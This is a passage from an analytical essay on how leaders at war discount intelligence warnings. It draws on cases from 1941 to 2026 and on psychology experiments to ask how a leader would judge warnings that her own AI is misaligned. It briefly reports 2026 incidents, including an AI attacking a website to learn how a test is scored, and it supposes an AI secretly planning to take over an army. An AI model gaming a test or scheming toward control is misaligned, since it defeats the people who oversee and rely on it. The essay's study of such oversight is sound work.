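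In the spring of 1973 Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, General David Elazar, took expensive precautions anyway, and no attack came. Historians disagree about whether Sadat postponed an attack or was bluffing. Either way, the episode raised Zeira's reputation and made precautions look wasteful. Egypt also repeatedly called up reservists that year and sent them home, so its preparations began to look routine.

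On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir and warned her that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Israeli intelligence thought he had added little to what it already knew. Egypt was massing forces by the Suez Canal, supposedly for an exercise. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote papers on 1 and 3 October arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack. His superior did not send them on to headquarters.

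On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. The next day a report by Zeira's analysts listed many signs of an Egyptian attack but concluded that Egypt was unlikely to start a war. According to the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, Zeira had also declined to switch on secret listening devices in Egypt and let his superiors think they were working. If so, Elazar was reassured because he heard of no warning from devices that were actually off. Zeira later defended his conduct in a memoir.

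Early on 6 October, Mossad's chief reported from London that Marwan expected war that day. Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused to strike first. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., before most of the reserves had reached the front. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

In 2003, Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski tried to explain the failure with the *need for cognitive closure*, a desire for a firm answer and a dislike of ambiguity. In experiments, people with a strong need for closure seize on an early answer and then resist changing it. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski argued that Zeira and his chief analyst on Egypt had this trait. They cited testimony that the two men were very confident, had little patience for long open discussions, and thought their job was to give policymakers a clear estimate.

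This fits the evidence and explains why other officers who saw the same reports were more worried. But Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski inferred the trait 30 years later, partly from the accounts of colleagues who knew how badly the two men had erred. If the theory had held up, an equally stubborn analyst would probably be remembered as calm. Meir also had some motive to discount the warnings, since her party was campaigning for re-election partly on the calm along the canal.

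### Israel before 7 October 2023

More than a year before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for the attack, which the Israelis code-named "Jericho Wall". According to the *New York Times*, the document of about 40 pages described a rocket barrage, drones that would disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Israeli officers thought Hamas could not carry out the plan.

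In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise had closely followed the attack plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". She disagreed and reminded her colleagues of the 1973 war. But no one in the exchange, including her, predicted that an attack was imminent. Young women conscripts who watched the border on screens also reported unusual training and digging. Several said afterwards that their commanders had ignored them. Hamas killed or captured many of the observers at their base.

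On the night before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active on phones in Gaza. This had happened before without an attack. Senior officers discussed the signs, thought Hamas might be holding an exercise, and took only limited precautions. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

The army published its own inquiries in February 2025, acknowledging that it had believed Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, and that it had dismissed the plan as unrealistic. In November 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed these inquiries and found a long-standing, systemic failure. It concluded that the army had high-quality intelligence that should have led to a warning. At the end of that year politicians were still arguing about who should appoint a commission to examine the government's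 part. The army's inquiries are therefore better evidence of what officers believed than of what Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu heard or wanted to hear.

The army also trusted its own equipment too much. Israel had spent about a billion dollars on a border barrier with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns, which made a mass crossing seem impossible. An officer who doubted the analyst's warning about Hamas was also relying on the barrier, which Hamas breached in dozens of places within hours.

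### The warnings about Ukraine

From late 2021 the American and British governments told their allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. They shared classified intelligence and published some of it. To find out why many allies were unconvinced, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Bias*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, interviewed 44 senior officials at NATO headquarters and in five member states. They also sorted 22 NATO members by how they saw the threat. Counting their lists gives this table:

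| | Thought a full-scale invasion likely | Did not, until very late |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Russia as an existential threat | 6 | 0 |
| Did not | 4 | 12 |

The six countries in the first row were Poland, the three Baltic states, Norway and Romania. Most had long memories of Russian power, and nearness to the enemy evidently did not stop them from believing the warning. But a government that already expects the worst of Russia will readily believe news of an invasion, so the table does not prove that these six governments weighed the evidence better. Ukraine, the most threatened country, is a counterexample. President Volodymyr Zelensky publicly played down the warnings in January 2022 and complained that they were causing panic and hurting the economy.

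The warners' record was one reason they were not believed. In *How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust*, Gaskarth (2020) writes that low trust in intelligence after Iraq affected British responses to later crises, from Syria to the Salisbury poisonings. Chatham House, in *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war*, describes lasting damage to American and British credibility. Some French officials thought Washington was deceiving them again. In *The Effect of Psychological Biases*, a chapter of the Hague study, a senior French officer says his colleagues thought the Americans were "trying to push us to something very aggressive".

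This doubt was understandable but misplaced, because the American government's motives had changed. In 2002 it wanted a war with Iraq and needed intelligence to justify it, whereas in 2021 it was trying to prevent a war in Ukraine and had ruled out sending troops. Even when the intelligence comes from the same agencies, a warning deserves more trust if the government giving it doesn't want to fight.

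Officials also had innocent explanations for what they saw. Russia had held large exercises in the area for years, and one Dutch officer recalled that this one "looked like a normal buildup". When intelligence officers at NATO headquarters presented images and numbers, their listeners asked why Putin would invade. A German official summed up the mood as "he has to be crazy to do it". The sceptics were right that an invasion would do Russia enormous harm, but they wrongly assumed that Putin saw it the same way.

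Some governments had reasons to want the warning to be false. Germany imported more than half its natural gas from Russia in 2020. *A Friendship Betrayed*, a chapter on Germany by Sweijs and colleagues, quotes an official who recalled "a very strong economic lobby", especially on gas. A Dutch officer said that people dismissed the idea "because we did not want it to happen". None of these governments was under attack, so the wish came from the consequences of believing the warning rather than from military danger.

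Critics also used the repetition of warnings to dismiss them. In *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, the British defence think tank RUSI notes that they mocked American and British statements as those of the "boy who cried wolf". News reports had named 16 February as a possible date for the invasion. When that day passed quietly, the warnings could look false, but Russia invaded eight days later, on 24 February.

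Even the warners' own side was divided. According to *Conclusions and Recommendations*, by Sweijs and colleagues, Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, recalled that three of his four advisers thought Putin was bluffing. In *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami*, Freedman and Freedman (2026) asked Admiral Tony Radakin, then head of the British armed forces, how Britain had decided to commit itself early to Ukraine, and he credited "extraordinary intelligence". Many allies had to take Britain's word for this intelligence because they could not examine its sources as Britain could.

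Sweijs and colleagues found seven biases but left it to later research to measure how much each one mattered. Their interviewees spoke after the invasion, when it was easier to admit a failure of imagination than dependence on Russian gas. The warners also overestimated the Russian army and underestimated Ukraine's ability to resist, as the sceptics did.

### The record and interests of people who warn about AI

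In these three cases the warning was about an enemy, and believing it meant preparing to fight. A misalignment warning is about the leader's own AI, and believing it may mean giving up her best defence. Facing an enemy therefore gives her a reason to doubt the misalignment warning, even though it would give her a reason to believe a warning about the enemy. All else being equal, she should find a misalignment warning harder to accept than Meir found King Hussein's warning.

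People who warn about AI also have a record that a sceptic can use against them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It described the delay as an experiment and did not predict a disaster, but some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution looks excessive now that far more capable models are in everyday use. But OpenAI was worried about people misusing the model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether anyone can detect misalignment.

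In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The laboratories didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. The signatories had warned of a growing risk without giving a date, so a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that they were wrong, although the letter can look like another false alarm. Those years don't support the warning either, and a leader has no easy way to tell which people giving such general warnings deserve her trust.

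Many of the people who warn about AI also sell it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Critics suspected them of advertising their products' power, or of encouraging regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. The executives may also have meant what they signed, and believed that others would build the technology if they did not. They had to give up very little to sign, so the statement doesn't show whether they were sincere.

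Costly actions are better evidence than words that a warner is sincere. OpenAI gave up nearly two months of sales by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It could still have had another motive, such as avoiding a lawsuit, but there were cheaper ways to get publicity.

Outside investigators and Britain's AI Security Institute documented some of the confirmed incidents of 2026, so warners no longer have to rely only on evidence from companies with products to sell. The incidents are also a reason to think misalignment is more common. If they raised the base rate in the earlier example from 1% to 3%, the chance of misalignment after the same alarm would be 24% instead of 9.2%.

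A sceptic could accept every incident report and still doubt the more frightening warnings, because attacking a website to learn how a test is scored is very different from secretly planning to take over an army. The steady flow of reports could also lead people to take later warnings less seriously. A minister who read that most of the incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page had done little damage might pay less attention to the next one.

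A leader should judge a warning about a particular AI mainly by how likely the warner would have been to give it if the AI were loyal. Suppose an engineer at the supplier, who could lose her job for speaking up, would warn the leader 30% of the time if the AI were misaligned and 3% of the time if it were loyal. Her warning raises a 1% estimate of misalignment to 9.2%, and the leader should refuse the AI. A rival supplier that wants the contract might warn the leader 60% of the time if the AI were misaligned and 40% of the time if it were loyal, so its warning raises the same 1% estimate only to 1.5%. If the rival also provides a test that the army's own staff can repeat, its motives hardly matter. But a leader who is losing a war might dismiss both warners as people with an agenda, the engineer perhaps because she signed an open letter in 2023.

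## Warnings treated as the enemy's manipulation

A leader at war may conclude that the enemy planted a warning about her AI, or encouraged the people who gave it, because the enemy gains if she gives up the AI. Unlike most of the errors described so far, this one requires an enemy. If leaders often make this error, they will listen less to warnings when they face an enemy.

### When usefulness to the enemy is evidence

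Any warning that persuades a leader to give up a powerful weapon helps her enemy, whether the warning is true or false, so she can't tell from its usefulness to the enemy whether it is true. The enemy does have a motive to plant such a warning, and how much that should worry her depends on how likely the enemy was to try and to succeed.

Suppose a leader starts with a 1% estimate that her AI is misaligned and uses the earlier test, which flags 80% of misaligned systems and 8% of loyal ones. Suppose also that the enemy can send her a fake alarm that looks exactly like a real one, and is equally likely to do so whether the AI is loyal or misaligned. The table shows what her estimate should be after she hears an alarm.

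| Chance that the enemy plants an alarm | Probability of misalignment after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% |

At the wartime threshold of about 5%, she should refuse the AI in the first two rows and accept it in the last two. A chance of about 8% that the enemy would plant an alarm is enough to change her decision. Suspicion can therefore be a good reason to set aside a warning she can't check.

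However, her estimate never falls below the 1% she started with. A warning that was probably planted should leave her about as worried as before. It would be reassuring only if the enemy were more likely to plant warnings about loyal systems than about misaligned ones. An enemy might do that if it knew which systems were loyal, but it would have to understand her AI better than she does.

The table is also based on a single warning that nobody can verify. If testers at four institutions give the same warning, the enemy may have recruited one of them, but probably not all four.

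### Experiments on proposals from an adversary

*Reactive devaluation* means rating a proposal or message lower because it comes from an adversary. In the 1980s Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in California about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Of the pedestrians told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

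Some of this caution was reasonable, because Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a plan that hurt his own country. But a plan can be good for both sides, and the pedestrians could judge its terms themselves. Ross and Stillinger also studied Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments in companies operating in South Africa. The students thought less of a compromise plan when they heard that the university was about to adopt it.

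In 2002 Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Ross reported similar results from a real conflict. Jewish Israelis rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government.

Participants in these experiments judged proposals and did not have to decide whether a factual warning was true. The researchers also told them who had written the proposals. A misalignment warning usually comes from the leader's own scientists or suppliers, so she would first have to persuade herself that the enemy was behind it. The experiments suggest how much she might then discount it.

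### Stalin and the British warnings

In the spring of 1941 Britain was fighting Germany and badly wanted the Soviet Union to join the war. On 3 April Winston Churchill sent Joseph Stalin a message, based on secret intelligence, that German tank divisions had started moving towards southern Poland. The British ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, doubted that it would help and delayed delivering it for more than two weeks. Meanwhile he hinted to Soviet officials that Britain might be tempted to make peace with Germany if the war dragged on. In May Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland on a peace mission of his own.

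Stalin suspected the British of trying to drag him into the war, or of preparing to make a deal with Hitler at his expense. In mid-June, shortly before Germany invaded on 22 June, the Soviet news agency TASS blamed talk of a German attack on forces hostile to both countries.

The British had a reason to warn Stalin whether or not Germany meant to attack, so their word alone was weak evidence. Stalin's mistake was to apply the same suspicion to evidence that Britain could hardly have invented. Soviet border troops could see the German build-up, and German aircraft kept flying over Soviet territory. On 17 June his security chief sent him a report from a Soviet source in the German air force's headquarters, saying that preparations for an attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the source a disinformer.

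It is unclear how much the warnings' British origin mattered, since Stalin rejected his own agents' warnings too. He also believed that Hitler would not fight on two fronts, and because the Soviet army was unprepared, he had good reason to hope that the warnings were false.

### Bohr and Oppenheimer

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the British and Americans who were building the atomic bomb. He warned that a nuclear arms race would follow the war unless they told the Soviet Union about the project in time and tried to agree on controls. He told Churchill this in May 1944, but the meeting went badly. In September Churchill and President Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr investigated, in case he leaked information to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr ought to be confined, or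 at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

Churchill had some grounds for concern. Bohr had discussed the project with an American Supreme Court justice, and the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had invited Bohr to Moscow. But Bohr had shown Kapitsa's letter to British officials and cleared his reply with them, and Cherwell defended him. A Soviet agent would also have been foolish to draw attention to himself by urging the prime minister to inform Moscow, and Klaus Fuchs, who was passing the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, kept quiet.

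Churchill could have rejected Bohr's plan without doubting Bohr's loyalty, because the plan meant giving up a secret for an uncertain agreement. Bohr's loyalty also had little to do with whether he was right about an arms race. Churchill could have asked other physicists how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, later chaired the scientific committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, weeks after Washington announced the first Soviet nuclear test, the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden's evidence included Oppenheimer's efforts to slow the hydrogen bomb.

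At a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-man board examined this opposition along with Oppenheimer's past Communist associations. The board found him loyal but voted two to one to recommend that he lose his security clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed it. The commission then voted four to one against him. It based its decision on his associations and character, and said it did not hold his opinion of the bomb against him. The US government nullified the decision in 2022.

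Oppenheimer had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, so some doubts about him had nothing to do with the hydrogen bomb. But his opposition to the bomb was very poor evidence that he was an agent, because that view seems to have been common among loyal scientists. All eight committee members at the October meeting, including Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, opposed the crash programme.

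### The Moscow concert hall

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately. On 19 March President Vladimir Putin told Russia's security service that such statements resembled blackmail and aimed to intimidate and destabilise Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow. The Islamic State claimed responsibility.

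Putin had reacted very differently before the full-scale war in Ukraine. In December 2017 he called President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg, and he thanked him for another in 2019. The warnings all came from the United States and concerned similar dangers, but relations had become much more hostile by 2024.

The comparison isn't perfect. The earlier tips were private and led to arrests, so they may have been more specific. The public warning in 2024 covered two days, and it could look like a false alarm once they passed without an attack. Putin's words may also have been for show. His security service was evidently still acting against Islamic State, since it announced on the day of the embassy's warning that it had foiled an attack by the group on a synagogue.

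### American claims that AI warnings help China

Before the incidents of 2026, politicians were already accusing AI safety groups of serving foreign interests. In November 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department asking for records on the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that had lobbied in Washington and was co-hosting an AI safety conference in San Francisco (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He argued that it should have registered as a foreign agent. He did not claim that it had Chinese backing. The influence he alleged came from an ally, but he complained that European-style rules would put the United States behind China.

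On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading laboratories to slow down. Two days later President Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". The post, quoted in Republic World's *WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!*, ended by telling traitors and leakers to beware. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump accused Democrats of stirring up the panic and argued that any slowdown would waste America's lead.

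Trump blamed Americans and said China benefited, but some of his supporters went further. *Trump* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, suggested that China had seeded panic in the United States before, and asked whether AI critics were being used for a similar propaganda effort. It gave no reason for suspecting this except that the panic would help Beijing.

Others judged the warnings by their effect on the AI race. Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview, and Huang told him that predictions of doom were "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race", according to PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026). If Huang meant that believing such predictions would slow the country down, he may be right, but that has no bearing on whether the predictions are true.

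Trump's argument about the lead assumes that China would not slow down too. A scholar of international relations disputes this in *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026). Chinese firms train their models partly on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who slows down when the boat does. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than Trump fears.

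In a second post on 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. They may be asking for it because they are frightened. Vice President JD Vance suggested another motive when he called the companies' requests "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. He seems to share the old suspicion that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

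It is hard to say how much rivalry with China shaped Trump's judgment. Basu notes that Trump had favoured fast AI development from the start, and that he compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which he also calls hoaxes. He might have rejected the warnings even if China had no AI industry. He does take some dangers from AI seriously. In June, RedState recounts, his administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds, and he cited his earlier action against the company as proof that the government could already control the industry. But the block addressed the danger of foreigners using American AI, and taking that danger seriously did not require him to slow AI development.

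### Chinese claims that the warnings protect an American lead

Many Chinese commentators also dismissed the warnings, but they thought the United States would benefit. Chinese media called them "fear marketing" by American firms that wanted to keep their lead, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which cites the New York Times. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, attributed the calls to an "ulterior motive" of maintaining market dominance. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic planned an enormous share offering, and that the company was still buying vast amounts of computing power. It also quoted David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to turn regulation to its own advantage.

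Amodei said that democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could while keeping the American lead over China (reported by Reuters and repeated in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He also supported continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he wanted China to stay behind. An American who accused him of helping China would find it harder to explain why he made any slowdown depend on keeping the American lead.

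Commentators in both countries saw the same warnings as helping the other side. They can't both be right about who would gain most from a slowdown, and neither view helps establish whether the systems are dangerous.

Despite distrusting American motives, the Chinese government took some of the danger seriously. In September it updated its AI safety framework, which echoed American fears about AI that improves itself, and officials issued warnings about rogue agents. China also had its own reasons to worry, because a government that relies on tight control of information is unlikely to want software that evades control.

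### How companies used the race with China

The suspicion that warnings help China draws on an argument that American technology companies have promoted for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its history. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

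Companies later used the argument against specific safety rules. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 proposals to the Trump administration for a national AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules for training data. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies that it says would help China overtake the United States.

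Transformer has a stake in this dispute, since its main funder is a foundation that is concerned with catastrophic risks and has also paid for research on AI policy. Transformer acknowledges that some people who make the argument sincerely believe it, and that people worried about AI safety, including Amodei, have also promoted it. A self-serving motive doesn't make a claim false, whether the claim is about the race or about the dangers of AI. But a leader who distrusts safety warnings because someone profits from them should also distrust companies that profit from the race.

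Opponents of safety warnings have also been accused of hidden campaigning. In November 2026 the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, alleged that more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably been paid to promote articles favourable to the industry, mostly without disclosing it. According to Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, some of the articles attacked "AI doomers" and others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. There is no conclusive link between Nvidia and the campaign. Anyone who treats usefulness to China as a sign of Chinese influence would also have to suspect the articles defending chip sales.

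### The evidence of foreign backing

China does run covert campaigns about American AI policy. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. Users in one group prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for social media posts criticising data centres, which they published while posing as Americans. Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026) reported that these efforts seemed to have had little or no effect. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, condemned the campaigns but acknowledged that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres.

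In August the social network X said it had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs an AI business that depends on data centres. Walker cites an August survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area.

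Several politicians claimed much more than this. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop". Two reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank with some sponsors who have interests in data centres, popularised the claim. Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* checked the reports and found little evidence that foreign efforts had shaped opinion. One Chinese state video cited in the reports had about 1,200 views, and their author called much of the opposition "indisputably authentic".

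The reports also blamed the Party for Socialism and Liberation, an American Marxist group that critics link to a businessman living in Shanghai. The party doesn't disclose its donors, so it is unknown whether he funds it. It had been active in 11 of the more than 500 places that had restricted data centres, and may have made a difference in some of them. *A ‘Grassroots’ Effort That Blocked a $5 Billion Data Center in Maryland* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall, claims that the party coached residents and organised protests against a project that failed in November. Even if it did, this doesn't show that Beijing directed the party or that the residents' objections were wrong.

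Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a planned data centre in Utah, also withdrew his claim to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government, admitting that he had none. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) describes this and examines a study by the security company Alethea, which found Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media spreading criticism of data centres. Alethea said it had not tried to measure their impact, and most of what they spread repeated American journalism and research. An enemy can have a motive to spread an accurate report.

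Trump kept using the argument after the midterm elections, in which anger about data centres contributed to heavy Republican losses. In late November he warned that the United States could lose its lead over China because of the backlash, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

All this evidence concerns data centres, and mostly electricity prices. Nobody appears to have published similar evidence about misalignment warnings. China could have been behind the main warnings of 2026 only if it had influenced rival American companies, independent investigators and a British government institute. Even that would not change the fact that Hugging Face was hacked. The suspicion that companies want favourable rules is more plausible, but it applies mainly to the rules they propose. It does not explain well the incident reports that helped lead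 to a lawsuit from California.

In a war the suspicion would be more reasonable, because the enemy would gain more from planting a warning and might have agents in the laboratory. A leader can protect herself by having her own staff repeat the test, but calling the testers traitors can make the problem worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the enemy plants an alarm. In the earlier table, an alarm then raised her estimate of the chance that the AI was misaligned to 6.1%, and she refused it. If fear of punishment makes her testers report only 30% of misaligned systems and 3% of loyal ones, while the enemy's agents act as before, an alarm raises her estimate only to 4.1%. She would then accept the AI, because she has silenced so many honest testers that an alarm is more likely to come from the enemy.

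## When an enemy makes leaders listen more closely

Danger can also make people take bad news more seriously. A leader who expects an attack may want to know about every fault in her defences, including those she might ignore if she felt safe. If this effect is strong enough, it could offset the wishful thinking and suspicion that an enemy also produces.

### Bad news under threat

Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, analysed the answers of 35 people in a London laboratory. They told 19 of them that they would give a speech on a surprise topic in front of judges, though the speech never took place. They also showed this group the room where the panel would sit and gave them hard sums to do in 30 seconds. The other 16 expected to write an essay that nobody would judge, and got easy sums.

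All the participants estimated their own chances of suffering each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. They then saw how common each one was among people like them, and later estimated their own chances again. Someone who guessed 20% for burglary and then saw a rate of 30% received bad news, while someone who guessed 40% received good news.

People in the calm group made better use of good news than of bad, as in earlier studies. The threatened group did not show this difference, because they made better use of bad news than the calm group did and about equal use of good news. The participants whose anxiety and skin conductance rose most also made the most use of bad news. The two groups remembered the rates equally well, so better memory does not explain the result.

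In a second experiment, 28 firefighters in Colorado did the task while on duty. The more anxious they felt, the smaller the gap between their use of good and bad news (a correlation of −0.51). Nobody had manipulated their anxiety, so the firefighters who felt anxious that day may have been gloomier people in general. Both samples are small, and having to give a speech is a mild threat compared with an invasion.

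Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, gave a similar task to 123 people in France, 65 of them during the pandemic and 58 before or after it. Those tested before or after the pandemic revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The gap shrank in the first lockdown, was still small in May 2021, and had returned by June 2022. A threat that lasts for months, such as a war, may therefore also shrink this gap.

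However, the gap shrank mainly because good news moved people less. Bad news moved them slightly more, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pandemic may not have caused the change, because everyone tested during it took part online and everyone else came to a laboratory. If the finding does apply to leaders, a threatened leader would be less impressed by a supplier's clean test results, which would help, but would not necessarily be more likely to believe a warning.

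### The dispute over optimism

Psychologists disagree about whether this task measures optimism. In 2016 Punit Shah and colleagues argued that the apparent optimism is a statistical artefact, because simulated people who reason perfectly can also appear optimistic. One problem is that the rates describe an average person. Someone in a tenth-floor flat might put her own risk of burglary at 10% and other people's at 40%. If she then learns that the average is 30%, the experimenters record bad news, although she has learned that burglary is rarer than she thought. Shah and colleagues also tried the task with pleasant events and found that people looked pessimistic. Real optimists should have revised more after good news about these events too.

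Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that few answers are misclassified in this way and that the bias survives when researchers correct for them. They blamed the pessimistic result on Shah's choice of events, most of which had low rates. Suppose the true rate is 20% and people guess at random between 0% and 100%. Those who guess too high are wrong by 40 points on average, and those who guess too low by 10. If everyone moves halfway towards the truth, the first group moves 20 points and the second 5. These people treat good and bad news alike, but they will look like pessimists if the event is pleasant and like optimists if it is a misfortune. Garrett and Sharot ran a new study of events whose rates centred on the middle of the scale, and found optimism about both pleasant and unpleasant events.

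Later studies have not settled the matter. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, used some of Shah's events, though with invented rates, and found optimism among 51 people. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found a similar imbalance with neutral events, which people have no reason to hope for or fear. They registered their plans for all three studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed those data, ran a new study with 100 people, and found no such imbalance in their main analyses. But they did not register the new study in advance, and they were defending their own earlier work.

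The dispute is less damaging to the finding about threat. Garrett and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups and gave both the same task, so a flaw in the task should have affected both. The threatened group made somewhat lower first guesses on some items, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

The dispute affects what the finding means. If the calm group was too optimistic, threat made people more accurate. But if Shah is right, the calm group may have judged fairly, and threat made the others too ready to believe bad news. A leader under threat would then be more likely to believe a misalignment warning whether or not it was true.

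It is also unclear how far the finding extends beyond personal misfortunes. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) concluded that people really are biased about their own risks, but that prior beliefs could explain a similar pattern in their estimates for the whole population. A leader deciding whether an AI is misaligned is judging a machine, although the leader would suffer personally if it were misaligned.

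### When fear helps and when it hurts

Engelmann and colleagues found nearly the opposite. People who feared a shock or a loss were worse at recognising the patterns that signalled it. These experiments differed from Garrett's in at least three ways that could explain the different results. The table compares both sets of experiments with the pandemic study and with two findings from earlier sections, one on employees due back at work in 2020 and one on the NATO members that felt most threatened by Russia before it invaded Ukraine.

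| Who was judging | Was the danger separate from the question? | Could they reduce the harm in question? | Was the evidence clear? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People expecting to give a speech | Yes | Partly | Yes | Used bad news more |
| People in the pandemic | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Used good news less |
| People expecting a shock or a loss | No | No | Often not | Wishful thinking |
| Employees due back at work | No | Hardly | No | Optimism about work |
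| NATO members that most feared Russia | No | Partly | No | Believed the warning |

The first two rows differ from the next two in all three respects, so these studies can't show which difference matters. The last row suggests that the danger doesn't have to be separate from the question leaders are judging, because these governments feared Russia and still believed a warning about it. They could also act on the warning, such as by strengthening their own defences, which may have made it easier to accept. But they already expected the worst of Russia, and being able to act is evidently not enough, since Israel ignored warnings in 1973 although it could have mobilised.

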